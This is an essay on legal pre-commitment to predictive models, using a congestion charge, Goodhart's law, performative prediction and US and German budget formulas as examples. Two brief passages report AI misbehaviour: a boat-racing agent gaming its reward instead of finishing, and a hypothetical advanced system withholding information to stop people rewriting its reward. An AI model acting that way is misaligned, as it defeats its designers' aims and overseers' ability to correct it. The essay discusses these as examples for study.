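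The doctrine has survived Posner and Vermeule's attack. Lawyers have long assumed that unrepealable statutes are both unconstitutional and undemocratic, according to *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015). Even if courts accepted all five premises, a legislature couldn't fully commit itself to a model by statute, because a constitutional amendment could overturn an entrenched statute, as Posner and Vermeule point out.

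### Constitutional clauses, amendable and unamendable

A legislature that wants more protection than a statute offers could try to put its rule into the constitution. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states (38 of 50). In *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, Gilbert treats entrenchment as a matter of degree and finds it even in company articles, church constitutions and city charters. Minneapolis, for instance, requires a unanimous council vote to amend its charter by ordinance.

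Such voting rules make change rarer, and Gilbert argues that they also make it smaller. Suppose a tax stands at 1 per cent, and three legislators would like it to be 2, 10 and 20 per cent. Under majority rule they may raise it to 10, since two of them prefer 10 to 1. If the decision has to be unanimous, the first legislator will block a jump to 10, and the tax may rise only to 2. If the three later want 3, 11 and 21, the tax can rise again, to about 3, but two of them are as unhappy as before. If opinion keeps moving in the same direction, the law keeps changing but the tax stays below what those two want.

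The same thing could happen to a traffic target in a city charter. If residents gradually came to want much less traffic, a council that needed unanimity to change the target might lower it from 800 a little every few years, but it would always be higher than residents wanted.

Some constitutions go further and include clauses that a legislature cannot lawfully amend, however large its majority. The US Constitution bars any amendment that would deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

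These clauses come closest to full pre-commitment, but they leave ways out. A state can consent to the change. Judges can change what a clause means by interpreting it differently. The people can also replace the whole constitution. The last article of the Basic Law provides for Germans freely adopting a new one, though lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would bind them in doing so. The German clause protects broad principles, but even a clause that fixed traffic at 800 cars an hour for ever would need somebody to decide what counts as a car.

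### Binding people who disagree

Whether a legislature should bind its successors is a separate question from whether it can. The first question is awkward because, as Elster noticed, each generation would like to bind the next without being bound by the last.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed a democratic objection to pre-commitment in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew in advance that the Sirens' song would make him want something mad, so his crew served him best by ignoring his orders. Waldron compares him with a woman who has settled her religious doubts, locks up her library and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. When her doubts return, she asks for the key. The friend can't easily say that her earlier self was the real one and her later self is mad, because she is only reconsidering a hard question.

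Waldron believes that people in politics usually disagree about rights and justice in good faith, and go on disagreeing after the vote. When the winners entrench their view, they keep one side of the argument in power after it may have lost its majority, rather than protecting the community from a fit of madness. The people they bind include many who never agreed and some who weren't yet born.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional constraints in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), arguing that they can enable people to do things they otherwise couldn't. The rules of grammar restrict what a speaker can say, but without them she couldn't say anything that others would understand. Similarly, a crowd can't govern itself until it has rules about who may vote, when, and how to count the votes. A generation that inherits such rules can spend its time on other problems, and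 it can change its government without fighting.

Holmes's reply works well for rules that make voting possible, though people disagree about those as well. It is much weaker for a particular policy, because a city can hold elections without a law fixing traffic at 800 cars an hour. Waldron's objection seems right here, because the shopkeeper and the resident have a real disagreement about the streets, and neither is tempting the city to act against its own judgment. The factory example gives the best reason to bind a later council in such a case. If delivery firms have bought electric vans because the council promised to let them in free for ten years, a new council that charges them breaks that promise and makes the next one harder to believe. That is a reason to keep the promise for ten years or compensate the firms, but it is not enough to justify fixing the target for ever.

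### Laws that last without legal protection

A legislature can make a law hard to repeal without including any provision about repeal. Social Security, the American public pension programme, rests on an ordinary statute that a majority in Congress could repeal. Yet Franklin Roosevelt boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. He had designed it so that workers paid a special tax for their pensions, and they came to believe that the government owed them the money. The programme also created a powerful group of supporters who would vote against anyone who threatened it.

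Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to the formal kind that works through legal rules. It is a form of entrenchment in fact, in which a rule persists because changing it is costly or beyond anyone's ability, although the law allows the change. They find three main methods:

- **Helping allies or weakening opponents.** In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.
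- **Changing who belongs to the political community.** A government that wanted strict climate laws to survive might drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on the country's politics.
- **Moving the decision elsewhere.** The same government might give the power to regulate emissions to an agency that shares its views and that later politicians would find hard to control.

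A council could use the first method with its congestion charge by spending the revenue on free buses. Any later council that wanted to abolish the charge would then have to explain to passengers why they must start buying tickets.

A law that has lasted a long time isn't necessarily entrenched. Laws against murder have lasted because almost everyone still wants them. Levinson and Sachs therefore count a law as entrenched only if something prevents a present majority from getting its way, and they admit that Social Security may simply have stayed popular. Their test makes sense but is hard to apply, because it requires knowing what a majority would choose without the obstacle. If a city has kept its charge for forty years, we can't tell from the text of the statute whether residents like the charge or have given up trying to remove it.

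Courts strike down unrepealable statutes but mostly ignore functional entrenchment, even when the two have the same effect. Levinson and Sachs find no fully persuasive justification for the difference. One practical reason is that a judge can find an unrepealable clause by reading the statute, whereas functional entrenchment is hard to single out because nearly every successful policy creates supporters who will defend it.

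### Powers to amend that nobody uses

Some laws stay in force even though nobody defends them. The American government stopped making presidential one-dollar coins for circulation in 2011, and the programme had ended by 2016. The law that created the programme still requires an annual report from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has recommended in each report that Congress abolish this requirement, but Congress hasn't done so.

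*Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford working paper, is named after the build-up of legal provisions that no longer do what legislators passed them to do. Some have lost their legal force, for example because a court struck them down, while others remain valid but apply to nothing. Ho and colleagues attribute the build-up to legislators' incentives. Voters notice a new law and may reward the politician who passed it, but hardly anyone notices when a politician removes an old one. No institution is responsible for finding obsolete provisions either, and finding them takes a long time. California's legislature gave its law revision commission about a year to find the statutes that a reform of the courts had made obsolete. The commission published the first part of its response in 2002 and the ninth in 2022.

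San Francisco's review of its mandatory reports shows the work involved in using the power to amend. Ho and colleagues built a search tool based on language models and worked with the city's lawyers to find every report that city law required. They found 528. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, could amend 488 of these requirements by ordinary vote. The lawyers then asked each department which reports still served a purpose. The planning department said it did not produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. One report it did produce overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40 per cent, and nobody had noticed. In July 2026 the Board voted 7 to 4 to delete or merge 174 of the 528 reports. Most of the rest stayed because officials or supervisors thought they were worth keeping.

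Any earlier Board could have cut these reports. The city attorney said that his office would never have taken on the project without the search tool, so the obstacle was largely the work of finding out what the law required. The same may not hold for a congestion charge, since drivers see the price every morning and will complain if it seems too high. But a detail inside the model, such as a definition that counts delivery vans as cars, could easily go unread for twenty years, like a report on evictions, and it would affect what people pay the whole time.

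### What amendability proves

Fagan is right that a legislature can't fully commit itself to a model, because a later legislature can amend any statute that refers to one. But it can also amend a statute that says "the charge is 4" or one that bans bicycles from a park, so his argument from amendment applies equally to statutes without models. If models raise a special difficulty, it has to come from the other part of his argument, that engineers must keep updating them.

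The argument covers a clause that nobody may amend only because people can replace a constitution. The possibility of revolt was a poor reason for saying that humans always keep their authority over machines, but it is good enough here because full pre-commitment would have to hold even against a revolution. But every law fails that standard, so it can't distinguish a law that will last a year from one that will last a century.

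The Acts of Union that joined England to Scotland, and later Great Britain to Ireland, included terms that Parliament meant to be permanent. In the nineteenth century Parliament passed laws that broke some of them, and the jurist A. V. Dicey took this as evidence that no Parliament can bind another. Dicey was right that Parliament had the power to break those terms, but it had left them alone for generations. Posner and Vermeule count the Acts as highly successful entrenchments because they held for longer than many constitutions have.

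## Why a model in the law must be either frozen or updated

Fagan's other reason for calling full pre-commitment impossible is that models need updates. This would matter even if no later council ever used its power to repeal the statute. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The world that a model describes changes.
2. If nobody updates the model, following it stops serving the aim of the law.
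3. If somebody updates the model, the law requires something different of people, although its text stays the same.
4. Somebody has to decide whether, when and how to update the model.
5. Therefore the legislature did not fully make its decision in advance.

### The charge doubles

When the council passed its congestion statute, traffic was 1000 − 50 × charge, so the model returned a charge of 4 and 800 cars an hour came into the centre. Suppose a bus company then closes several routes. Many people who would once have taken the bus to avoid paying now have to drive, and each unit of money keeps away 25 cars instead of 50:

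traffic = 1000 − 25 × charge

If the engineers leave the model alone, it still returns 4, and 1000 − 25 × 4 = 900 cars arrive. Drivers go on paying under a law that was meant to hold traffic at 800 and no longer does. If the engineers fit the model to the new counts, the calculation becomes

800 = 1000 − 25 × charge

25 × charge = 200

charge = 8

The charge has doubled, though the text of the statute has not changed. Traffic falls back to 800, and the remaining drivers pay a total of 6,400 an hour instead of 3,200.

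Drivers complain, and the council caps the charge at 5. Traffic is then 1000 − 25 × 5 = 875. The cap is a new political decision, because it helps people who have to drive at the expense of people who live beside the road. The original vote hadn't settled that choice. At the time, a charge of 4 meant 800 cars, so a councillor who cared about clean air and one who mainly wanted a low charge could both vote for the statute. They had no reason to discover their disagreement until the buses stopped.

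The council could still have committed itself to a formula by keeping the old model for ever and accepting 900 cars. Repeal aside, that commitment would have been complete, though it would not have been a commitment to 800 cars. Engineers must update a model only if the legislature wants the law to keep achieving its aim. Once the world has changed, a legislature may have to choose between fixing the calculation and pursuing the result.

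### Why models stop working

The bus closures changed drivers' behaviour for reasons unrelated to the model. Engineers call this drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes "concept drift" as the problem of learning from data whose pattern shifts over time, whatever the cause. A model works on new cases only if they resemble the cases it learned from, and nobody can train an algorithm on future data, as the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt points out in *Code-Driven Law* (2020).

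The law itself can also make its model out of date. The economist Robert Lucas explained how in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in an argument now called the Lucas critique. He criticised the use of large models, fitted to past economic data, to simulate untried policies. The numbers in such a model summarise how people have decided to spend, invest and set prices. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes them, and the model's numbers no longer describe how people behave.

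Suppose a government announces an extra income tax for one year. A model fitted to past falls in income predicts that people will spend less. But people who know the tax will soon end may spend almost as much as before. The share of their remaining income that they spend would then rise at once, and the model's forecast would be too low.

A model can forecast well and still have this problem. Lucas noticed that forecasters often refitted their equations, and that after a run of errors in one direction they shifted an equation to cancel them. This gave good short-term forecasts, but their accuracy was no evidence that the model could predict what would happen under a different policy.

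The council's figure of 50 could have the same weakness if it came from a trial that drivers expected to end. During a trial, someone might leave the car at home for a month and take the bus. Once the charge is law, the same person might sell the car, which would make traffic respond more strongly to the charge, or persuade an employer to pay the charge, which would make traffic respond less. In either case, the council would have fitted its model to drivers who had not yet heard of the commitment, and the commitment would have changed what they did.

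People may also change what the model measures. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was discussing targets for the money supply and, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, considered this a throwaway remark, but it became known as Goodhart's law. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a model that predicts how well a child will do at school partly from the number of books at home. Parents who discover this can buy books, and the model will predict better results for their child whether or not anybody reads them.

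Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, calculate how large an error such behaviour causes and how to correct it. Suppose the council exempts drivers whose need to drive scores highly enough, and each work trip in a driver's log adds 2 points. Drivers can invent trips, but inventing more of them takes disproportionately more trouble:

| Invented trips | Points gained | Trouble, measured in points | Net gain |
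|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Every driver does best by inventing two trips, so every score is 4 points too high. A council that knows this can correct each score by subtracting 4. Drivers will still invent two trips, because anyone who stopped would lose 4 points and save only 2 points' worth of trouble. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, in which everyone spends effort on manipulation that gains them nothing.

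The council can make this correction before the law takes effect, so Goodhart's law doesn't always make a later update necessary. But the council has to know how hard it is to cheat. If somebody starts selling an app that invents trips, drivers will invent far more than two, and subtracting 4 won't be nearly enough. If some drivers find cheating easier than others do, no single subtraction will correct everyone's score.

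### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues study a more general problem. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Sometimes a prediction is useful because people can stop it from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions predicting an illness early enough to prevent it.

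Leave the charge aside for a moment, and suppose that the city publishes a traffic forecast each morning. When the forecast is high, some drivers stay at home:

traffic = 1200 − 0.5 × forecast

When the city forecasts 1,000 cars, only 700 come. The engineers retrain the model on that result and it forecasts 700, but then 850 come. A forecast of 850 brings 775 cars, and a forecast of 775 brings about 812. With more retraining the forecast settles at 800, because 800 cars come when the city forecasts 800.

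A model that has reached this point is performatively stable. To define this exactly, let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that arise when that model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that gives the smallest average ℓ on data from D(θ*)

A model is stable if no other model would make better predictions in the world it has helped to create. Engineers who retrained it would get the same parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this definition to a mixture of several models, so a system can count as stable without always using the same parameters.

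Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. If drivers reacted more strongly to the forecast, so that traffic was 2000 − 1.5 × forecast, a forecast of 800 would still come true. But starting from a forecast of 900, retraining would give 650, then 1,025, then about 462, moving further from 800 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is shaped roughly like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point and a small change in the model doesn't change the data too much.

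A legislature might want to freeze a performatively stable model because it needs no updates to correct for changes that the model itself causes. The model can still become inaccurate for other reasons. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, but a bus closure breaks that assumption.

A stable model also doesn't necessarily serve the law's aim. Traffic could equally settle at 950, with a model that correctly predicts 950 every morning. The stable model may not be the most accurate one either. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction influences how a biased coin lands. With suitable numbers, the stable model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. A forecast of 83 per cent would raise the true figure to only 77, yet its average squared error would be smaller, because a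 more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If engineers judge a model of drivers purely by its accuracy, they may prefer one that makes drivers more predictable, even though the council didn't ask for that.

### Law in words and law in code

Unforeseen situations also arise under laws that don't contain models. If a park bans bicycles and somebody rides an electric scooter there, a judge can decide whether the scooter counts as a bicycle without anyone rewriting the ban. Hildebrandt argues that writing law as computer code removes this flexibility.

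She calls such law "code-driven" and claims it freezes the future. Because each term in a program needs an exact meaning, the programmer settles every case in advance, including those nobody has imagined, as with the registers of emergency vehicles. A court that applies a standard such as "good faith" can consider new circumstances and must give reasons for its interpretation.

Hildebrandt doesn't think machine learning solves this, because somebody still has to set a threshold in advance, such as how tired a driver must be before an insurer raises the premium. The choice of data also restricts what a model can detect. The company that made COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, considered 137 possible factors and found seven with a strong correlation. If an eighth factor becomes important, somebody will have to rebuild the program to include it.

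Hildebrandt is right that code freezes the future if nobody changes it, but engineers can rewrite a program overnight, while a court may take years to reinterpret a statute. A more important difference is who adapts the law. A judge usually adapts it one case at a time, in public, after hearing from the person concerned, whereas an engineer who changes the definition of a car does so for every driver at once, perhaps without explaining it to anyone. The power to amend didn't account for this difficulty, which is special to models because courts already have a procedure for adapting other statutes.

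### Aims that leave things out

The council's target of 800 cars an hour is exact but incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that designers give an AI system to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

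A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that people usually can't write one, because they can't think of every situation, drafting takes time and money, and a court may be unable to check some of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar obstacles in designing AI systems and call errors in the stated objective "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, a program that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also calls complete contracts infeasible for AI systems, because nobody can list every situation the systems might meet.

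Suppose a flood hits the centre, and so many people want to fetch their relatives that 2,000 cars an hour would come in without a charge. If each unit of money still keeps away 25 cars, the model calculates

800 = 2000 − 25 × charge

charge = 48

The model has done what the statute requires. The councillors would surely have suspended the charge, but they weren't thinking about floods when they wrote the law. They could add an exception for floods, but they would then need another for gas leaks, and another for the next unforeseen emergency.

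Some lawyers expect better data and predictions to remove this kind of uncertainty from the law, an end point the legal scholar Ben Alarie calls the "legal singularity". Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, object that a system of AI judges would treat legal decisions as the output of static or unambiguous rules in a "societal vacuum". With better data, the council might have known that a flood was coming, but it would still have had to decide whether people rescuing their parents should pay 48.

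### Fixing the update rule in advance

The council could try to keep the decision for itself by putting an update rule in the statute: "Each month the charge rises by 1 for every 25 cars above 800, and falls by 1 for every 25 below." When the buses stop, 900 cars come at a charge of 4. The rule raises the charge by 4 to 8, and traffic returns to 800. No engineer has decided on the update, so the fourth premise, that somebody must, is false unless the council's original vote counts as that decision.

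The rule works so well because its 25 matches the number of cars that each unit of money keeps away. Suppose a railway opens and each unit again keeps away 50 cars. At a charge of 8, only 600 cars come, so the rule subtracts 8 and driving becomes free. Next month 1,000 cars come and the rule adds 8 again. The charge will keep switching between 0 and 8 indefinitely. Traffic will average exactly 800 cars, but people who have to drive in every day will find the law absurd.

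A more cautious rule, which changed the charge by 1 for every 100 cars above or below the target, would settle on the right charge both before and after the railway opened. But somebody would have to replace the old rule with the cautious one. If the council wants to decide that in advance too, it needs a rule for changing the update rule, and that rule could also be wrong. King, Dignum and Jonker describe the same layering in institutions in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, where some rules determine when a change to another rule is valid. For example, a rule may make a majority vote count as a change in the law.

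In practice, the regress has to stop somewhere. If it stops at a rule that nobody is allowed to change, the council has frozen that rule instead of the model, and the council will miss its aim when something happens that the rule can't handle. The regress may instead stop with people who can change the rules as they see fit, but then they still have a decision to make.

Update rules can still be useful. A good one might handle every change in drivers' response for thirty years, in ways the council had decided in advance. But a rule that uses only traffic counts can't respond to anything else. If every car became electric and quiet, and residents no longer minded 1,200 of them, the rule would still charge enough to keep traffic at 800.

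### Letting the model learn by itself

If the charge used reinforcement learning, nobody would have to choose between 25 and 100. The program could find 8 after the bus closures and return to 4 after the railway opened, even if nobody had noticed that drivers were behaving differently.

But the way the program learns is itself a complicated update rule. Its designers have to choose how quickly it responds to new data, how often it experiments and how to calculate the reward. If it responds quickly, it may treat one snowy week as a permanent change. If it responds slowly, the city may have months of heavy traffic after the buses stop. The program could learn how quickly to respond, but its designers would still have to choose how it learned this.

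With a learning program, nobody has to approve each update, so the fourth premise fails here too. The program might double the charge because too few drivers stayed away at 5, 6 and 7. The conclusion still holds, but in a more worrying form. Nobody decided, in advance or later, that the charge should be 8, because the council committed itself to a method of finding prices and ceded the choice of price to the program.

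It also keeps the same aim, which may be incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced system might predict that people will rewrite its reward, and might withhold information to stop them. A program that can only set a price cannot do this, but one that also wrote the council's reports on how well the charge was working might, so the council should get those reports from somebody else.

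### Choosing only measurable, undisputed aims

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by using models only for aims that everyone shares and anyone can measure. A council might require street lights to come on at sunset, as calculated by an astronomical model. Publishing the calculated times doesn't change when the sun sets, so the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law don't apply, and the model will stay accurate for a very long time.

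However, full pre-commitment works in this case only because the decision is not political, since political decisions by definition involve disagreement. The agreement may also not last. Residents might later want darker streets to help them sleep or to save electricity. The astronomical model would still be correct, but the council would face a dispute about whether to follow it.

Aims that are easy to measure can also be poor substitutes for what people want. Traffic counters measure cars, but the council presumably wanted fewer cars for the sake of cleaner air and faster buses. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) sets out four kinds of Goodhart failure identified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four could affect the charge:

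- **Regressional:** the measure matches the goal only roughly. Two streets with 800 cars an hour can have very different air.
- **Extremal:** the connection changes at extreme values. Cutting traffic from 1,000 to 800 may speed up the buses, while cutting it from 200 to nothing may make no difference to them.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal went together without one causing the other. If the air was clean on quiet Sundays because the factories were closed, keeping cars out on a Tuesday may not clean it.
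- **Adversarial:** people game the measure. Drivers could use a street without a traffic counter.

An employer who pays only for results that are easy to measure has a similar problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that, in economic models, such pay can lead workers away from what the employer really wants.

How much harm this does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps are. A council would find this hard to judge because it learns mostly from ordinary days. The charge may serve its purpose well for twenty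 years and then do great harm during one flood, with little warning in the earlier data.

### What a legislature can still commit itself to

A council can still make several partial commitments. They have different effects when the buses stop:

| What the council fixes in advance | Charge | Cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The original formula | 4 | 900 |
| The target of 800, with an update rule that finds the right charge | 8 | 800 |
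| The same target and rule, with a cap of 5 | 5 | 875 |

Drivers can rely on the price under the formula, and residents can rely on the amount of traffic under the target. With the cap, drivers know the most they will pay, but residents can't count on traffic meeting the target of 800. The council could also require a vote before the charge goes above 5. The rule would then handle ordinary updates, and the council would decide what to do if meeting the target became unexpectedly expensive for drivers.

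Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same approach in contracts. People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later, and plan either to renegotiate it or to let a third party fill the gap. A council could likewise review its target every five years, in case everyone buys electric cars, and let a court or an official suspend the charge in an emergency such as a flood. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason for such reviews. If resources are limited and a machine's objective covers only some of the things people value, then under certain conditions pursuing that objective indefinitely makes overall welfare arbitrarily low. Letting people update the objective over time can produce better results.

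A freeze of, say, ten years can also be sensible if firms like those that bought electric vans need a fixed charge to plan around. The council accepts that its model may become inaccurate in that time, but it can estimate how much that might cost, which it can't do for a permanent commitment.

Whichever commitment the council chooses, it has a reason to publish its update rule and keep to it. Lucas concluded that a government can hope to predict how people will respond to a policy only if those people understand it too. If engineers changed the method every month without telling anyone, drivers would have to guess what was coming, and their behaviour would be harder to predict. Lucas thought that economists could compare the likely effects of different rules, but had no scientific way to do the same for officials whose future decisions nobody knew. He didn't claim to have shown that fixed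 rules produce better results than officials who are free to use their judgement.

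## What happened to laws tied to formulas and code

Legislatures tied laws to formulas long before they could have tied them to machine learning models. Some of those laws stayed in force long enough for their results to become unwelcome, so they can show how much a legislature achieves by committing to a calculation in advance.

### Deficit targets that Congress kept moving

By 1985 the American federal deficit had reached $212 billion. Democrats in the House disliked President Reagan's plan to cut domestic programmes while spending more on defence, and Republicans in the Senate thought his planned deficit was still too high. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which takes its name from three senators, left the question of what to cut open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), it set a maximum deficit for each year,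 starting at $171.9 billion in 1986 and reaching zero in 1991, with this procedure to enforce it:

1. Each August the president's budget office and Congress's budget office estimated the next year's deficit and averaged any differences.
2. The Comptroller General, who heads the government's auditing office, reviewed the estimate and reported to the president.
3. If the deficit was going to exceed the target by more than a set margin, usually $10 billion, the president had to order cuts to close the gap. Half came from defence and half from other programmes, by a uniform percentage within each half. Social Security and several programmes for the poor were exempt.
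4. The cuts took effect unless Congress found other savings first.

Officials did the calculation, but this was otherwise step three on the scale of machine involvement, because the cuts happened if nobody acted. Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, later testified that he had wanted the threat of cuts to force a compromise and had never wanted the cuts to happen.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of the president signing it. The Act's defenders argued that the Comptroller General's duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical". A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because the Comptroller General had to judge facts about the economy and interpret the Act to work out which calculations it required. The majority held that he was therefore executing the law, which the Constitution didn't allow an officer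 removable by Congress to do. Two justices went further and thought he was making national policy, which only Congress as a whole may do.

The justices objected to who was doing the calculation, so the ruling doesn't forbid tying spending to one. They expressly left open whether Congress had delegated too much. But their reasoning applies to any model that depends on a forecast. Somebody has to guess how fast the economy will grow next year, and a slightly higher guess can make a cut unnecessary.

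In 1987 Congress gave the final decision to the president's budget director. It also revised the deficit targets, which were less than two years old, raising the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponing the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

Politicians could also meet a deficit target on paper without actually reaching it. Reischauer (1990), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House subcommittee that the Act had encouraged over-optimistic forecasts and accounting tricks such as moving pay days from one year into another. The president claimed that his budget for 1991 met that year's target of $64 billion, but Reischauer's office expected it to produce a deficit of $131 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described one-time savings that let politicians claim to have met the targets while the government went on borrowing.

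The automatic cuts did take effect three times, but only the first survived in full. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, lists what became of them:

| Year | Automatic cut | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took full effect |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | Congress withdrew it after two months, as part of a budget agreement |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced it to $4.55 billion |

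In these three years the actual deficit exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average.

In the autumn of 1990, the president's budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion against the target of $64 billion, so the Act required cuts of 34.7 per cent in covered defence programmes and 31.6 per cent in other covered programmes. Congress and the president agreed on a different plan and replaced the system in November, a little under five years after it began.

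Reischauer thought the Act had some benefit and had held back new spending. The deficit fell from 5.3 to 2.9 per cent of national output between 1986 and 1989, though partly because of Social Security surpluses that Congress had arranged earlier. He blamed the Act's failures mainly on deep disagreement over how to reduce the deficit, and doubted that any new procedure would resolve it.

The replacement was less ambitious. It capped some spending and required that new laws, taken together, not increase the deficit. One automatic cut took effect in 1991, removing $13 from each million dollars of domestic spending under the cap. Congress prevented larger cuts. The government kept a running balance of what new laws had added to the deficit, and in December 2002 Congress set the balance for the next four years to zero, so the calculation required no cut.

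### Seventeen exceptions for doctors

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors a fixed fee for each service. In 1997 Congress tied the yearly change in these fees to a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate, because fixed fees alone did not limit how many services doctors provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* explains how the formula worked. The agency that runs Medicare set a spending target that grew with doctors' fees, the number of patients, national output per person, and changes in the law. It then compared the target with all spending on doctors' services since April 1996. Fees rose faster than the cost of running a practice if spending was below the target, and rose more slowly or fell if it was above.

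The formula raised fees by 5.5 per cent in 2000 and 5 per cent in 2001, more than twice as fast as doctors' costs rose. Then the economy slowed and spending overtook the target, so the formula cut fees by 4.8 per cent in 2002. Congress overrode every later cut.

| Period | Change under the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% |
| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
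| January to June 2008 | −10.1% | +0.5% |
| January and February 2010 | −21.3% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |
| January to March 2014 | −20.1% | +0.5% |

The cuts grew because Congress overrode the fees without changing the target. From the end of 2006, each override also required the agency to calculate the next fee as if the override had never happened. Suppose a doctor gets $100 for a service and the formula cuts 5 per cent a year. In the first year Congress freezes the fee at $100, but the formula's fee falls to $95. In the second year the formula cuts that $95 by 5 per cent, to $90.25. If Congress does nothing that year, the doctor's fee drops by almost 10 per cent at once, so Congress has a stronger reason to override the formula than the year before.

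By April 2014 it had passed 17 such laws, two of which lasted a month each. In 2010 it missed its own deadline three times, and the third time it had to restore the fees retroactively.

Congress could have repealed the formula at any point, but it faced two obstacles. No alternative had broad support, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), and budget rules made repeal look expensive. Congress's budget office has to assume that the law will take effect as written, so it counted every future cut as money saved, even though Congress had always cancelled such cuts. Its July 2012 estimate put the cost of freezing fees for ten years instead at $273.3 billion. Repeal became easier to afford a few months later, when spending on doctors' services slowed and the estimate fell to $138 billion.

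The formula also changed while it was in force. In 2003 Congress replaced each year's economic growth with a ten-year average. In 2010 the agency stopped counting drugs that doctors administer, since doctors can't control the prices, and recalculated the earlier years without them. Congress hadn't voted on this new definition, which moved the date when spending first passed the target from the second quarter of 2002 to the first quarter of 2005.

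Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, eighteen years after enacting it, when a 21 per cent cut was about to take effect. The American Medical Association's *Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA)* (2015) gives the votes as 392 to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate. Congress replaced the formula with yearly changes written into the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015) lists these as mostly rises of 0.5 per cent until 2019, no change from 2020 to 2025, and small rises after that. Congress has continued to intervene even with the changes fixed in law. According to KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians*, Medicare's other payment rules led to a 2.83 per cent cut in 2025 in the rate used to calculate fees, and that July Congress voted for a one-time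 increase of 2.5 per cent.

The formula may have kept fees down, even though twelve years of overrides make it look like a complete failure of commitment. Doctors who expected to lose a fifth of their fees had reason to welcome a freeze, and they might have demanded more without that threat.

### A German limit that depends on an estimate

Both American rules were ordinary statutes, which a majority could change. In 2009 Germany put its limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, into its constitution, where an amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers. *How the debt brake could be developed further*, from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, says that until 2024 the federal government could run a structural deficit of up to 0.35 per cent of national output and the states none.

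"Structural" means that the deficit leaves out the effect of booms and recessions. To remove that effect, federal officials estimate potential output, which is what the economy would produce with its workers and machines in normal use. If actual output is lower, the government may borrow more. Suppose that output is 4,000, potential output is 4,100, and each unit of missing output costs the budget 0.2 in lost taxes and extra benefits:

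permitted borrowing = 0.35% × 4,000 + 0.2 × (4,100 − 4,000) = 14 + 20 = 34

If economists then lower their estimate of potential output to 4,050, the government is allowed to borrow only 24, even though its revenue and spending have not changed.

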